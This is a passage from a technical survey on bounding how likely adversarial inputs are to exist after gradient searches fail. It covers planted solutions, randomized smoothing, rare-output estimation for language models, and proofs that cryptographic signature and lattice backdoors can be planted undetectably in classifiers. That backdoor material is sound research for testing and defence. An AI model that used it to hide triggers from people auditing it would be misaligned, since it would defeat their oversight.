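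The result therefore depends on how p is distributed. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is

M = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

With 99 failures, M is 1%, and a tester who began with b = 50% ends with about a 1% probability that a solution exists. From there, each tenfold increase in runs divides that probability by about ten.

A uniform distribution is optimistic, because it implies that half of all solutions are each found by more than 50% of runs. If instead a fifth of solutions have a p of zero and the rest follow the uniform distribution, then M = 0.2 + 0.8/(n + 1), which never falls below 0.2. With b = 50%, the probability that a solution exists never falls below 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, however many runs fail.

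With uniform starting points and a continuous margin, p isn't exactly zero, because a run can always happen to start on a solution. But if p is so small that nobody could ever run enough restarts, the difference from zero has no practical effect. The last column of the next table shows an intermediate case, with p spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one. A value between one and ten in a million is then as likely as a value between 10% and 100%. All the figures assume b = 50%.

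| Failed runs | p uniform from 0 to 1 | A fifth of solutions have p = 0 | p spread over a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1% | 22% | 44% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 17% | 38% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 17% | 31% |
| 99,999 | 0.001% | 17% | 12% |

After 999 failures, the three assumptions give probabilities of 0.1%, 17% and 31%, and we can't tell from the failures alone which assumption is right. Boender and Rinnooy Kan argue that the initial assumptions in their method matter less as runs accumulate. That is reasonable for their problem, where runs keep returning to known minima, so we can estimate the sizes of the basins. When every run fails, we learn only that any solution is hard to find, so the assumption about very small values of p still affects the probability.

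Each failure also reduces the expected benefit of the next run, because earlier runs would probably have found an easy solution. Under the uniform assumption, if a solution exists, the first run has a 50% chance of finding it, but after 99 failures the next run has only about a 1% chance.

### Measuring the miss probability with planted solutions

A tester can avoid guessing how p is distributed by running the complete attack, with all its restarts, on planted solutions and counting the misses. If it succeeds on 60 out of 60, the observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The calculation is the same as for failed runs, with successes and failures exchanged. If the true miss rate is M, the attack succeeds 60 times in a row with probability (1 − M)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

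M = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The 60 successes therefore exclude a miss rate above 4.9% at the 95% level. The limit is one-sided because the tester only wants to know how high the miss rate could be. When the attack misses some planted solutions, the limit is the miss rate M at which that many misses or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a Clopper–Pearson limit, and de Amorim uses one to bound how often k-means++ returns to its best result.

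| Planted solutions | Missed | Observed miss rate | Upper limit at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 512 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Sixty successes support a miss rate below 5%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many planted solutions.

The tester can put the limit into the formula for the probability that a solution exists. With b = 50% and M = 4.9%, that probability is about 4.6% after a failed search. This figure assumes that M applies to the solutions the tester cares about, but the limit covers only solutions planted in the same way, and natural solutions can be harder to find.

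The 60 cases must also be sampled independently from the models and inputs that the tester wants to draw conclusions about. Planting 60 solutions around one image in one network tests the attack under nearly the same conditions 60 times. Running the attack 60 times on a single planted solution is even less informative about M, because it measures only that solution's p. If that p is 90%, the attack will look reliable even if it always misses solutions in other networks.

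Tuning can also invalidate the limit. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend adjusting the difficulty of the binarization test until a good attack finds nearly every planted solution. A tester who changes the attack or the difficulty until 60 out of 60 runs succeed has selected a favourable result, so the 4.9% limit no longer holds. The tester can get a valid limit by holding both constant and then running the attack on new planted solutions.

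Planted solutions can also help the tester decide how many restarts to use. Suppose the attack finds all 60 within 100 restarts. If it found them all within the first three, the other 97 added little for solutions of this kind. If several took more than 80, a search with 50 restarts would have missed them, and slightly harder solutions would probably need more than 100. The tester should then raise the number of restarts and measure M again on new cases, because the old bound applies only to the search with 100 restarts.

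## Which bounds do not depend on the gradient search?

Repeated runs and planted solutions both measure a particular search, so the bounds they give change when the tester changes the attack. Some other methods don't use gradient descent. A few can prove that no adversarial input exists, but most bound or estimate how common adversarial inputs are.

### Covering the allowed set

If a tester can prove a limit on how fast the margin changes, each evaluation of the network also limits how low the margin can be at nearby inputs. Suppose the narrow valley in the two-valley example went down to 0.3 instead of −0.3. The steepest slope on the line would then be 70. The tester divides the line into 120 equal cells and computes the margin at the centre of each. No point is more than 1/240 from a centre, so the margin there can be at most 70/240, or about 0.29, lower. Every centre has a margin of at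 least 0.3, so these 120 evaluations prove that there is no solution on the line, however many local minima it has.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose the margin can fall by at most 10 between an image x₀ and the edge of its allowed set. If the margin at x₀ is above 10, a single evaluation proves that the image is safe. If it is only 6, the tester can split the set into cells by halving the range of every coordinate. The centre of each cell is half as far from its edge, so a margin above 5 at every centre would be enough. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so this produces 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells.

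Ten billion evaluations are enough to test every combination of 46 values per coordinate for a network with six inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, they are enough to test every combination of two values for each of 33 coordinates, with the other 3,039 held fixed.

### The share of the allowed set

Random sampling works in any number of dimensions and bounds the share of allowed inputs that are adversarial. If a tester draws n inputs at random from the allowed set and none is adversarial, the formula for repeated failures gives an upper bound of about 3/n on that share, with 95% confidence. Unlike the per-run success probability p, this share doesn't depend on any attack.

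The limit can't show that the share is zero. A proven slope limit would connect the two questions, because it sets a minimum size for the region of solutions around each one. In the example where the margin changes by at most 10 over a distance of ε, every allowed input within ε/10 of a solution with a margin of −1 is also a solution. If that solution is in a corner of the box, these inputs span a twentieth of the range in each coordinate. In 3,072 dimensions, they could fill as little as one part in 10³⁹⁹⁷ of the box, which is too small for any practical number of samples to rule out.

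### Multilevel splitting

Estimating a small share directly takes too many samples, but it is possible to estimate it as a product of larger ones. This method, multilevel splitting, dates from 1951. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to neural networks. In terms of the margin, it works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the allowed set.
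2. Keep the 1,000 with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them is the new level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy at random 1,000 times, and reject any move that leaves the allowed set or raises the margin above the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

Suppose a tenth of the inputs survive each of eight rounds, and 30% of the inputs after the last round have a negative margin. The estimated share of adversarial inputs is then 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or three in a billion. This estimate takes about 80 million evaluations, while direct sampling would need about 3.3 billion to find ten adversarial inputs.

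Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a collision-detection network with six inputs and 500 safety properties. An exact verifier had already shown that 172 of the properties had counterexamples and 328 did not. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Direct sampling missed eight of them, even with ten billion samples and about three minutes per property. Both methods correctly estimated zero for the other 328. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting's estimates agreed with direct sampling wherever direct sampling was practical.

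Splitting doesn't use gradients, but it needs a route to the solutions along which the margin keeps falling. In the two-valley example, about 200 of the first 10,000 inputs would start in the narrow valley, so the method would find the solution. If that valley covered only a millionth of the line, there would be a 99% chance that none started there. Then all the copies would collect near 0.50, where the margin never falls below 0.4, unless the random moves were long enough to jump over the crest. Each round would cut the estimate by about a factor of ten without finding a solution.

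The method therefore needs a cut-off below which it reports zero. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set this cut-off at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Direct sampling cannot measure shares anywhere near that small. But a region that spans half the range in each of 3,072 coordinates has a share of only 10⁻⁹²⁵, so the method would report zero for it even if it estimated the share perfectly.

### Importance sampling

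Another way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is to sample from a distribution that makes the failure common, then correct for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average over samples from q is then an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability if q can produce every input that causes a failure.

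Suppose a model fails only when three positions in a prompt hold three particular tokens, and each of these tokens has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the failure probability is 10⁻⁹. The tester raises the probability of each token to one half, so an eighth of the samples fail. Each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹, and the expected average over all samples is 10⁻⁹, which matches the true failure probability. With 1,000 samples, the estimate is typically off by about 8%.

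Now suppose a different set of three tokens also causes the failure, with the same original probability, but the tester doesn't know this. The true failure probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁹. The new distribution roughly halves the probability of every other token, so the second kind of failure appears about once in eight billion samples, with a weight of 8. The estimate is still correct on average, but with 1,000 samples it will almost always be about 10⁻⁹, half the true value. The samples will agree closely, so the tester will see no sign that a failure is missing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

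Importance sampling depends on a search if the tester uses one to choose the sampling distribution q. If the search misses one kind of adversarial input, q will usually miss it too.

### Randomized smoothing

Random sampling can give a guarantee against every input in a region if the tester changes the classifier. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image and adds Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. It then classifies the noisy copies and returns the most common answer.

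Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the original classifier gives the correct class with a probability of at least p_A under this noise, and p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the certified distance R is 0.58.

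The proof works because moving the image only moves the centre of the noise. The noise distributions around the original and moved images overlap, so a small move can't take much probability from the correct class. That class loses the most if the classifier's border is a flat surface perpendicular to the move, and even then it keeps a majority up to the distance R. The bound holds however jagged the original classifier's border is, and masked gradients don't affect it because calculating it doesn't require gradients.

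The tester has to estimate p_A by sampling, so the certificate holds only with some level of confidence. If the classifier labels all of 100,000 noisy copies correctly, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 3.8σ. The other 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample makes R too large. Ten times as many copies would raise R only to about 4.35σ.

The limit also applies to Euclidean distance. In 3,072 dimensions, a Euclidean ball of radius R = 0.58 covers an L∞ box only up to ε = 2.6/255, because the corners of the box are √3072 times as far from its center as its faces are.

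The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. In the two-valley example, with σ = 0.1 and assuming the margin is positive beyond both ends, adding noise to the input 0.97 gives a point in the narrow stretch of solutions less than 2% of the time. The certificate therefore extends about 0.2 in each direction, which includes the solution at 0.99, where the original classifier is still wrong. To benefit from the certificate, the developer has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for every image.

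### Estimating the steepest slope

CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses random samples to estimate the slope limit that a covering proof needs. It draws batches of random points near an image, computes the gradient of the margin at each point and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme-value theory, which describes the statistics of maxima, to these slopes and takes the upper end of that distribution as the steepest slope anywhere nearby. Dividing the image's margin by this slope gives an estimate of the distance within which no adversarial input exists.

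The samples can miss the steepest part. In the two-valley example, the slope is at most 1.25 on 98% of the line and 130 on the rest. For an input at 0.97, where the margin is 0.99, a tester who sampled only the gentle part would calculate a safe distance of about 0.99/1.25 = 0.79, but the nearest solution is 0.018 away. Extreme-value theory can extend a pattern in the samples, but these samples contain no sign of a slope of 130.

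Goodfellow showed in 2018 that masked gradients systematically cause CLEVER to overestimate the safe distance. If a network first rounds each pixel value, which masks its gradient, CLEVER finds a steepest slope of zero and calculates an infinite safe distance, even though adversarial inputs remain. Webb and colleagues, citing Goodfellow, say CLEVER's supposed lower bound is often larger than the size of a change already known to fool the network.

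CLEVER's theory assumes a limit on the slope, which a function with jumps does not have. Replacing each jump with a very steep, very narrow ramp would satisfy the assumption, but random samples would still almost always miss the ramps.

### Rare outputs of language models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a test with known answers. They drew random prompts from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a model's top-scoring next token would be a particular rare one.

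The three models had one, two and four layers. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts to find the true probabilities. They then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 model calls per estimate, so direct sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two kinds of method. The first is gradient-guided importance sampling. ITGIS samples individual tokens more often if the gradient suggests that they raise the target's logit. MHIS takes a random walk through whole prompts, proposing swaps based on the token search method GCG, so it can exploit combinations of tokens.

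The second kind extrapolates from the model's activations without searching for a prompt that produces the target. The simpler version, GLD, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit and fits a bell curve to the results. QLD splits each vector of final activations into the part along a chosen direction and the remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns about 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target.

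Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss, so lower is better. The first row is the best single guess for all tokens and represents direct sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
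| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better, but it has to find prompts that produce the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard cryptographic function. The model can produce a given output, but nobody can feasibly find an input that makes it do so. Estimating that output's probability is still easy, because one can treat the hash as random. Extrapolation could work in such cases, although QLD's assumption of independence is poor. QLD's results improved with many more samples, but levelled off at a higher loss than the importance samplers.

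None of these estimates is a bound. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many of the estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a tester wouldn't have the true probabilities in practice. On the same test without the adjustment, the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates were generally too high.

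Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the final activations. With a loss that penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The splitting method samples from a distribution fitted to real activations, and where that fit was poor, some of its estimates were far too low.

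### Estimates without samples, and random outputs

ARC has since tried to calculate probabilities from a network's weights without running it. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate the distribution of activations at each layer and calculate how the next layer changes it. For sufficiently wide random networks of fixed depth, they prove that this can match the accuracy of sampling with less computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the computation needed for N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%.

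These networks have random weights, and the method would need changes to handle trained ones. That is still far off, since ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on a model with only 432 parameters from *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small models.

Other follow-ups deal with randomness in a model's replies. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues that measures how often individual queries produce a behaviour, then uses extreme-value theory to forecast the risk over many more queries. Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and use gradients to alter the model's weights until the failure becomes common, then sample from the altered model and reweight the results. In their most easily checked test, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, even when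 training was counted.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shifts the model's activations instead of its weights. Its estimates of how often models flattered users or made things up were at least as accurate as those from direct sampling at every sample size. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but regularly moves effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the failure. All three methods estimate how often a given prompt leads to a failure, so another prompt could still cause it far more often.

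### Chance and adversaries

A limit on the probability of failure is enough when inputs arise by chance and some risk is acceptable. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues) points out that it is trivial to show that failures exist for a self-driving car in a city. It is more useful to know how often they happen. If a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per input, a system that receives ten billion inputs should fail about ten times, and its operator can decide whether that is tolerable.

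This reasoning fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. Even if only a very small share of inputs is adversarial, the attacker may succeed nearly every time, as PGD does on ordinary image classifiers. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be suitable when there is an effective adversary, because the counterexamples may have a probability below the cut-off or even zero.

For text, a low enough upper bound on the probability of failure would prove that no prompt of a given length causes it, because there are only finitely many such prompts. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deliberately hidden misbehaviour with a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. If all 20-token prompts from GPT-2's vocabulary are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so a proven bound below that would rule out failure on all of them. Random sampling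 can't provide this bound, since it would need about three times as many samples as there are prompts. Extrapolation could in principle produce such a small number, but only as an estimate, and Wu and Hilton tested its accuracy only down to 10⁻⁹.

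## Can solutions exist that no efficient search finds?

Adversarial inputs can be impossible to find with gradient search or any other practical method, as the inputs in Wu and Hilton's hash example are. Computer scientists have proved several versions of this claim, which differ in how natural the networks are and in what the proofs assume.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the input and the network's output. Looking for an adversarial input in an L∞ box is a case of this problem. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and here the check is a single run of the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if an efficient method for it would also give an efficient method for every other problem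 in NP. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for any NP-complete problem.

The proof turns a logic formula into a network, as the designer of the SAT ReLU benchmark did. The formula consists of clauses that each join three terms with "or", for example

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

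and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network receives a, b and c as numbers, 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not a" as 1 − a. For each clause, it computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − sum of the three terms)

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. With two clauses, let the margin be 1.5 − (y₁ + y₂). It is −0.5 when both clauses are true and at least 0.5 otherwise, so an adversarial input is exactly a choice that makes the formula true. A formula with 300 variables has about 10⁹⁰ possible choices.

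If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, a = b = c = 1/3 also makes both clauses output 1, even though 1/3 stands for neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added a component to force each input close to 0 or 1, but as printed, its condition also holds for every value in between. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero would work, because in this range it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

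The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that without them the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. With ReLUs, the problem can still be hard when the network has few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes all the variables of a formula in the digits of a single number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The search then runs along a line, as in the two-valley example, but every extra variable doubles the number of points to check.

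Proving that a network is robust is the opposite problem, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several versions of it are co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, which few experts expect, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness.

### From the hardest networks to random ones

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so an efficient search could succeed on nearly every network that people train and fail only on networks built from difficult formulas. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units, Katz and colleagues' verifier did much better than the worst case, always needing to split on far fewer than 300 units.

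To show that a search fails more broadly, one needs a method that reliably generates hard cases. Cryptography depends on such methods, since an encryption scheme is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to guess. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that hidden adversarial inputs require the same kind of hardness. If one can efficiently generate inputs for the classifier, and attackers with unlimited computing time succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, then it is possible to generate logic formulas that have solutions no efficient algorithm can find. Nobody has proved that such formulas exist, so every result of this kind must assume that some problem is hard.

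### Solutions behind a digital signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, and wants nobody else to be able to do so.

The construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message.

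The company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The altered network treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. It gives the original classifier's answer unless the signature is valid, in which case it can give a different one. The company can sign any application, so every input has an adversarial input close to it.

An outsider who has all the weights may notice that the network checks signatures, but can't find an input on which its output differs from the original network's, because that would require forging a signature. No efficient algorithm can do this, including one that follows gradients through the check. If each message had exactly one valid 256-bit signature, a random guess would be right about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts.

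The original classifier may have its own adversarial inputs, which an ordinary attack can find. If it has none, the altered network still has one near every input, but no efficient search finds any of them.

Garg and colleagues had already used signatures as a defence. In their invented task, every genuine input carries a valid signature, and the classifier rejects inputs without one. An attacker who changes the message has to forge a new signature, which takes unlimited computing time. They acknowledge that the task could be called ad hoc and leave open whether the idea can help with practical problems such as image classification.

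A defence can neutralize the hidden inputs without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a method similar to randomized smoothing protects against changes much smaller than the noise it adds. But a dishonest company that knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

### Undetectable backdoors can have easy solutions

Someone who studies the weights can find the check in the signature construction, but Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction hides the backdoor itself. The company trains a simple network with one hidden layer exactly as agreed, but tampers with the random numbers that set the first layer. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even given all the weights and the training data. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors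 in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend this to any training method, if the developer scrambles the finished network with a cryptographic technique before releasing it. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

Adversarial inputs can be easy to find even in a network with an undetectable backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. The paper credits this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Undetectability guarantees only that the altered network looks like an honestly trained one, which may itself have many adversarial inputs that are easy to find.

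### Pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction avoids this weakness. It concerns a different unwanted behaviour, in which a network gives nearly the same output for two different inputs. This matters when the network turns each image into a list of numbers and a system treats images with similar lists as similar. The network has the form

F(x) = g(Ax)

and must meet three conditions:

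- A is a table of random normal numbers that turns n inputs into a smaller number m, and training leaves it unchanged.
- Training may choose the remaining layers g freely, provided that they change the distance between any two points by a factor between α and β, both above zero.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Because g can't shrink distances much, two outputs can be nearly equal only if the difference between their inputs, z, makes every entry of Az close to zero. A count shows that such differences exist. There are 2ⁿ ways to fill z with +1s and −1s. Each of the m entries of Az has a typical size of √n, and the chance that its size is below κ√n is about 0.8κ when κ is small. The expected number of suitable z is therefore 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ, which reaches one when κ is about 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). With n = 1,000 and m = 50, some z should bring the size of all 50 entries below 0.00004,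 although their typical size is 32.

The proof that such a z is hard to find assumes that no efficient algorithm solves every case of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An algorithm that often found such a z for random tables A would also solve the hardest cases of these lattice problems. The result therefore covers typical networks in this class, whereas NP-completeness covers only the worst case.

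Under the assumption, if n grows no faster than a power of m, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a nonzero z that brings every number in Az below 1/m^ε, for any fixed ε above zero. This limit shrinks slowly as m grows, while the best solutions that exist improve exponentially with n/m.

An honestly trained network of this form, with nothing planted in it, also starts with a random table, so it almost certainly contains pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs that no efficient search can find.

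A dishonest trainer can still gain an advantage by choosing z first and then drawing a table that nearly cancels it. Adding z to any input then gives a second input with almost the same output. The main theorem says that the altered and honest networks differ statistically by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithms, so no test can distinguish them much better than that, however long it runs. The trainer's pairs are closer together than anyone else can find by a factor of at least about

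(α/β) × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2+ε))

If we ignore ε and the theorem's unspecified constants, the statistical difference is about 0.1 and the factor is about 10²⁷ when n = 10,000, m = 100 and α is close to β.

### Why whole numbers matter

Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, show that the search becomes hard when the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Neither restriction alone makes it much harder. If the inputs can be any real numbers, standard linear algebra gives a nonzero z with Az exactly zero, because A has more inputs than outputs, and one can shrink z to fit the range. If the inputs must be whole numbers but can be any size, one can scale z up until rounding hardly changes its direction.

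They measure a solution by how much A shrinks it compared with a typical vector. If every entry must be −1, 0 or 1, A shrinks the best solution that exists to about 3^(−n/m) of the typical length, while their best efficient algorithm finds one that A shrinks to about √(m/n) of it. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Inputs per output, n/m | Best solution that exists | Best that the efficient algorithm finds |
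|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.10 |

Two pieces of evidence suggest that no efficient algorithm can do much better than the known ones. A geometric argument rules out a family of algorithms that choose the entries one at a time. If the lattice assumption holds, every efficient algorithm is ruled out, but only for solutions that shrink to well below 1/√n. A better algorithm could still exist for solutions between that range and what known algorithms achieve.

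Images also consist of whole numbers, but rounding rarely spoils an ordinary attack on a classifier, because the margin only has to be below zero. Here the two outputs have to agree extremely closely. With whole numbers up to 255, rounding a real-valued solution reduces the difference between the outputs to about 1% of its typical length, again ignoring constants. If a system treats outputs that close as equal, an attacker can easily find such pairs, and the search becomes hard only when the system requires much closer agreement.

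Text prompts are discrete too, but the poor record of some token searches doesn't prove that the same kind of hardness is responsible.

### Experiments with planted pairs

Bogdanov and colleagues planted a solution in tables with 100 inputs and ran three search algorithms on them. The first picks the single input whose change affects the output least. The second chooses the entries of z one at a time, and the third rounds a real-valued solution. They gave the last two 100 runs each. The table shows the length of Az for the best z each found:

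| m | Planted solution | Single input | One entry at a time | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The best κ found by search was roughly 200 to 400 million times the planted κ. But the planted solutions were far better than any a random table would contain. For m = 10, the count above gives a κ of about 0.001 for the best natural z made of +1s and −1s, while the planted κ was around 10⁻⁹. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often searches miss natural solutions. The statistical guarantee also doesn't hold for planted solutions this extreme, though Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could tell a planted table from a random one.

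A planted solution can also be so good that it becomes easy to find. LLL, a standard algorithm for lattice problems, recovers planted solutions when κ is small enough. In tests with up to 50 inputs and n = 10m/3, it failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). With more than 50 inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make it fail.

They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network's fixed first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A simple classifier applied to the network's output was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the three conditions and still learn something useful. Adding the planted pattern to a picture of an ankle boot changed the output much less than replacing the picture with one of another boot. But the theorem guarantees little at this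 size, because 2^(n/m) is only about 8 while √n × √m is 448, so the formula gives a factor far below 1 unless the unspecified constant is large.

### No bound for all networks

If digital signatures are secure, no efficient search can find an adversarial input at least 95% of the time on every network that has one. Consider a classifier that rejects every loan application, and so has no adversarial inputs. Suppose a company then adds a check that approves any application with a valid signature. The signed applications are now adversarial inputs, and finding one requires forging a signature. An efficient search that succeeded 95% of the time would therefore break the signature scheme.

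The claim still fails with more restarts, because a search with any practical number of restarts is still an efficient algorithm. On such networks, it misses existing solutions with probability close to 100%, so a failed search barely changes the probability that a solution exists.

NP-completeness alone gives a weaker result. If NP-complete problems have no efficient randomized algorithm, every efficient search misses more than 5% of the time on some network. But that network may differ for each search, and nobody may know how to construct it. With signatures, a single method produces networks that defeat every efficient search.

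A valid bound on the miss probability must therefore either apply only to some networks, as the theorems on random networks do, or allow impractical amounts of computation, as complete verifiers do. However, "efficient" describes how running time grows with network size, so exhaustive search may still be feasible for a small enough network.

### What about ordinarily trained models?

The strongest reason to take these results seriously for ordinary models is that the hardness Bogdanov and colleagues found comes from random tables that compress data, which are a standard tool in machine learning. They didn't have to build a cryptographic program into the network.

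The networks Bogdanov and colleagues studied still differ from ordinary ones in important ways. Their first layer stays fixed, while ordinary training changes it. The usual ReLU breaks the condition on distances, so they gave it a slight slope below zero. An ordinary classifier also breaks the condition when it reduces its internal numbers to ten class scores, so their Fashion-MNIST network produces a list of numbers instead. They suspect the result extends to other compressing tables but haven't proved it. Even for their own class of networks, the theorem concerns nearly equal outputs and doesn't show that misclassified images are hard to find.

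Signature checks are even less likely to arise by accident, because training would have to produce an exact cryptographic computation. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights from those that a network learns from tampered training data. Learned backdoors rely on triggers that a moderately sized network can learn to recognize from examples, so cryptographic hardness is unlikely, but a tester without examples of the trigger may still find it hard to discover.

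By contrast, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that an efficient attack always finds adversarial inputs if the classifier has a constant rate of ordinary errors and the input's coordinates are independent of one another, as random bits are. For an input with n coordinates, the attack changes a number of them proportional to √n. With 10,000 coordinates, √n is 100. The theorem doesn't cover Garg and colleagues' signed inputs, because the signature depends on the message, or natural images, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

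The experiments on ordinary image classifiers give no sign of cryptographic hiding, but on large networks nobody can check what the attacks missed.

A model from an untrusted developer is a different case, because the developer may have built it to defeat the tester's search. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern image classifiers, and defences that inspect the weights failed to counter them in experiments. The paper doesn't prove that the backdoors are fully undetectable. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how the weights of trained networks are distributed, which nobody has yet. Without that description, it is also hard to see how anyone could prove that ordinary training never produces solutions that efficient searches miss.
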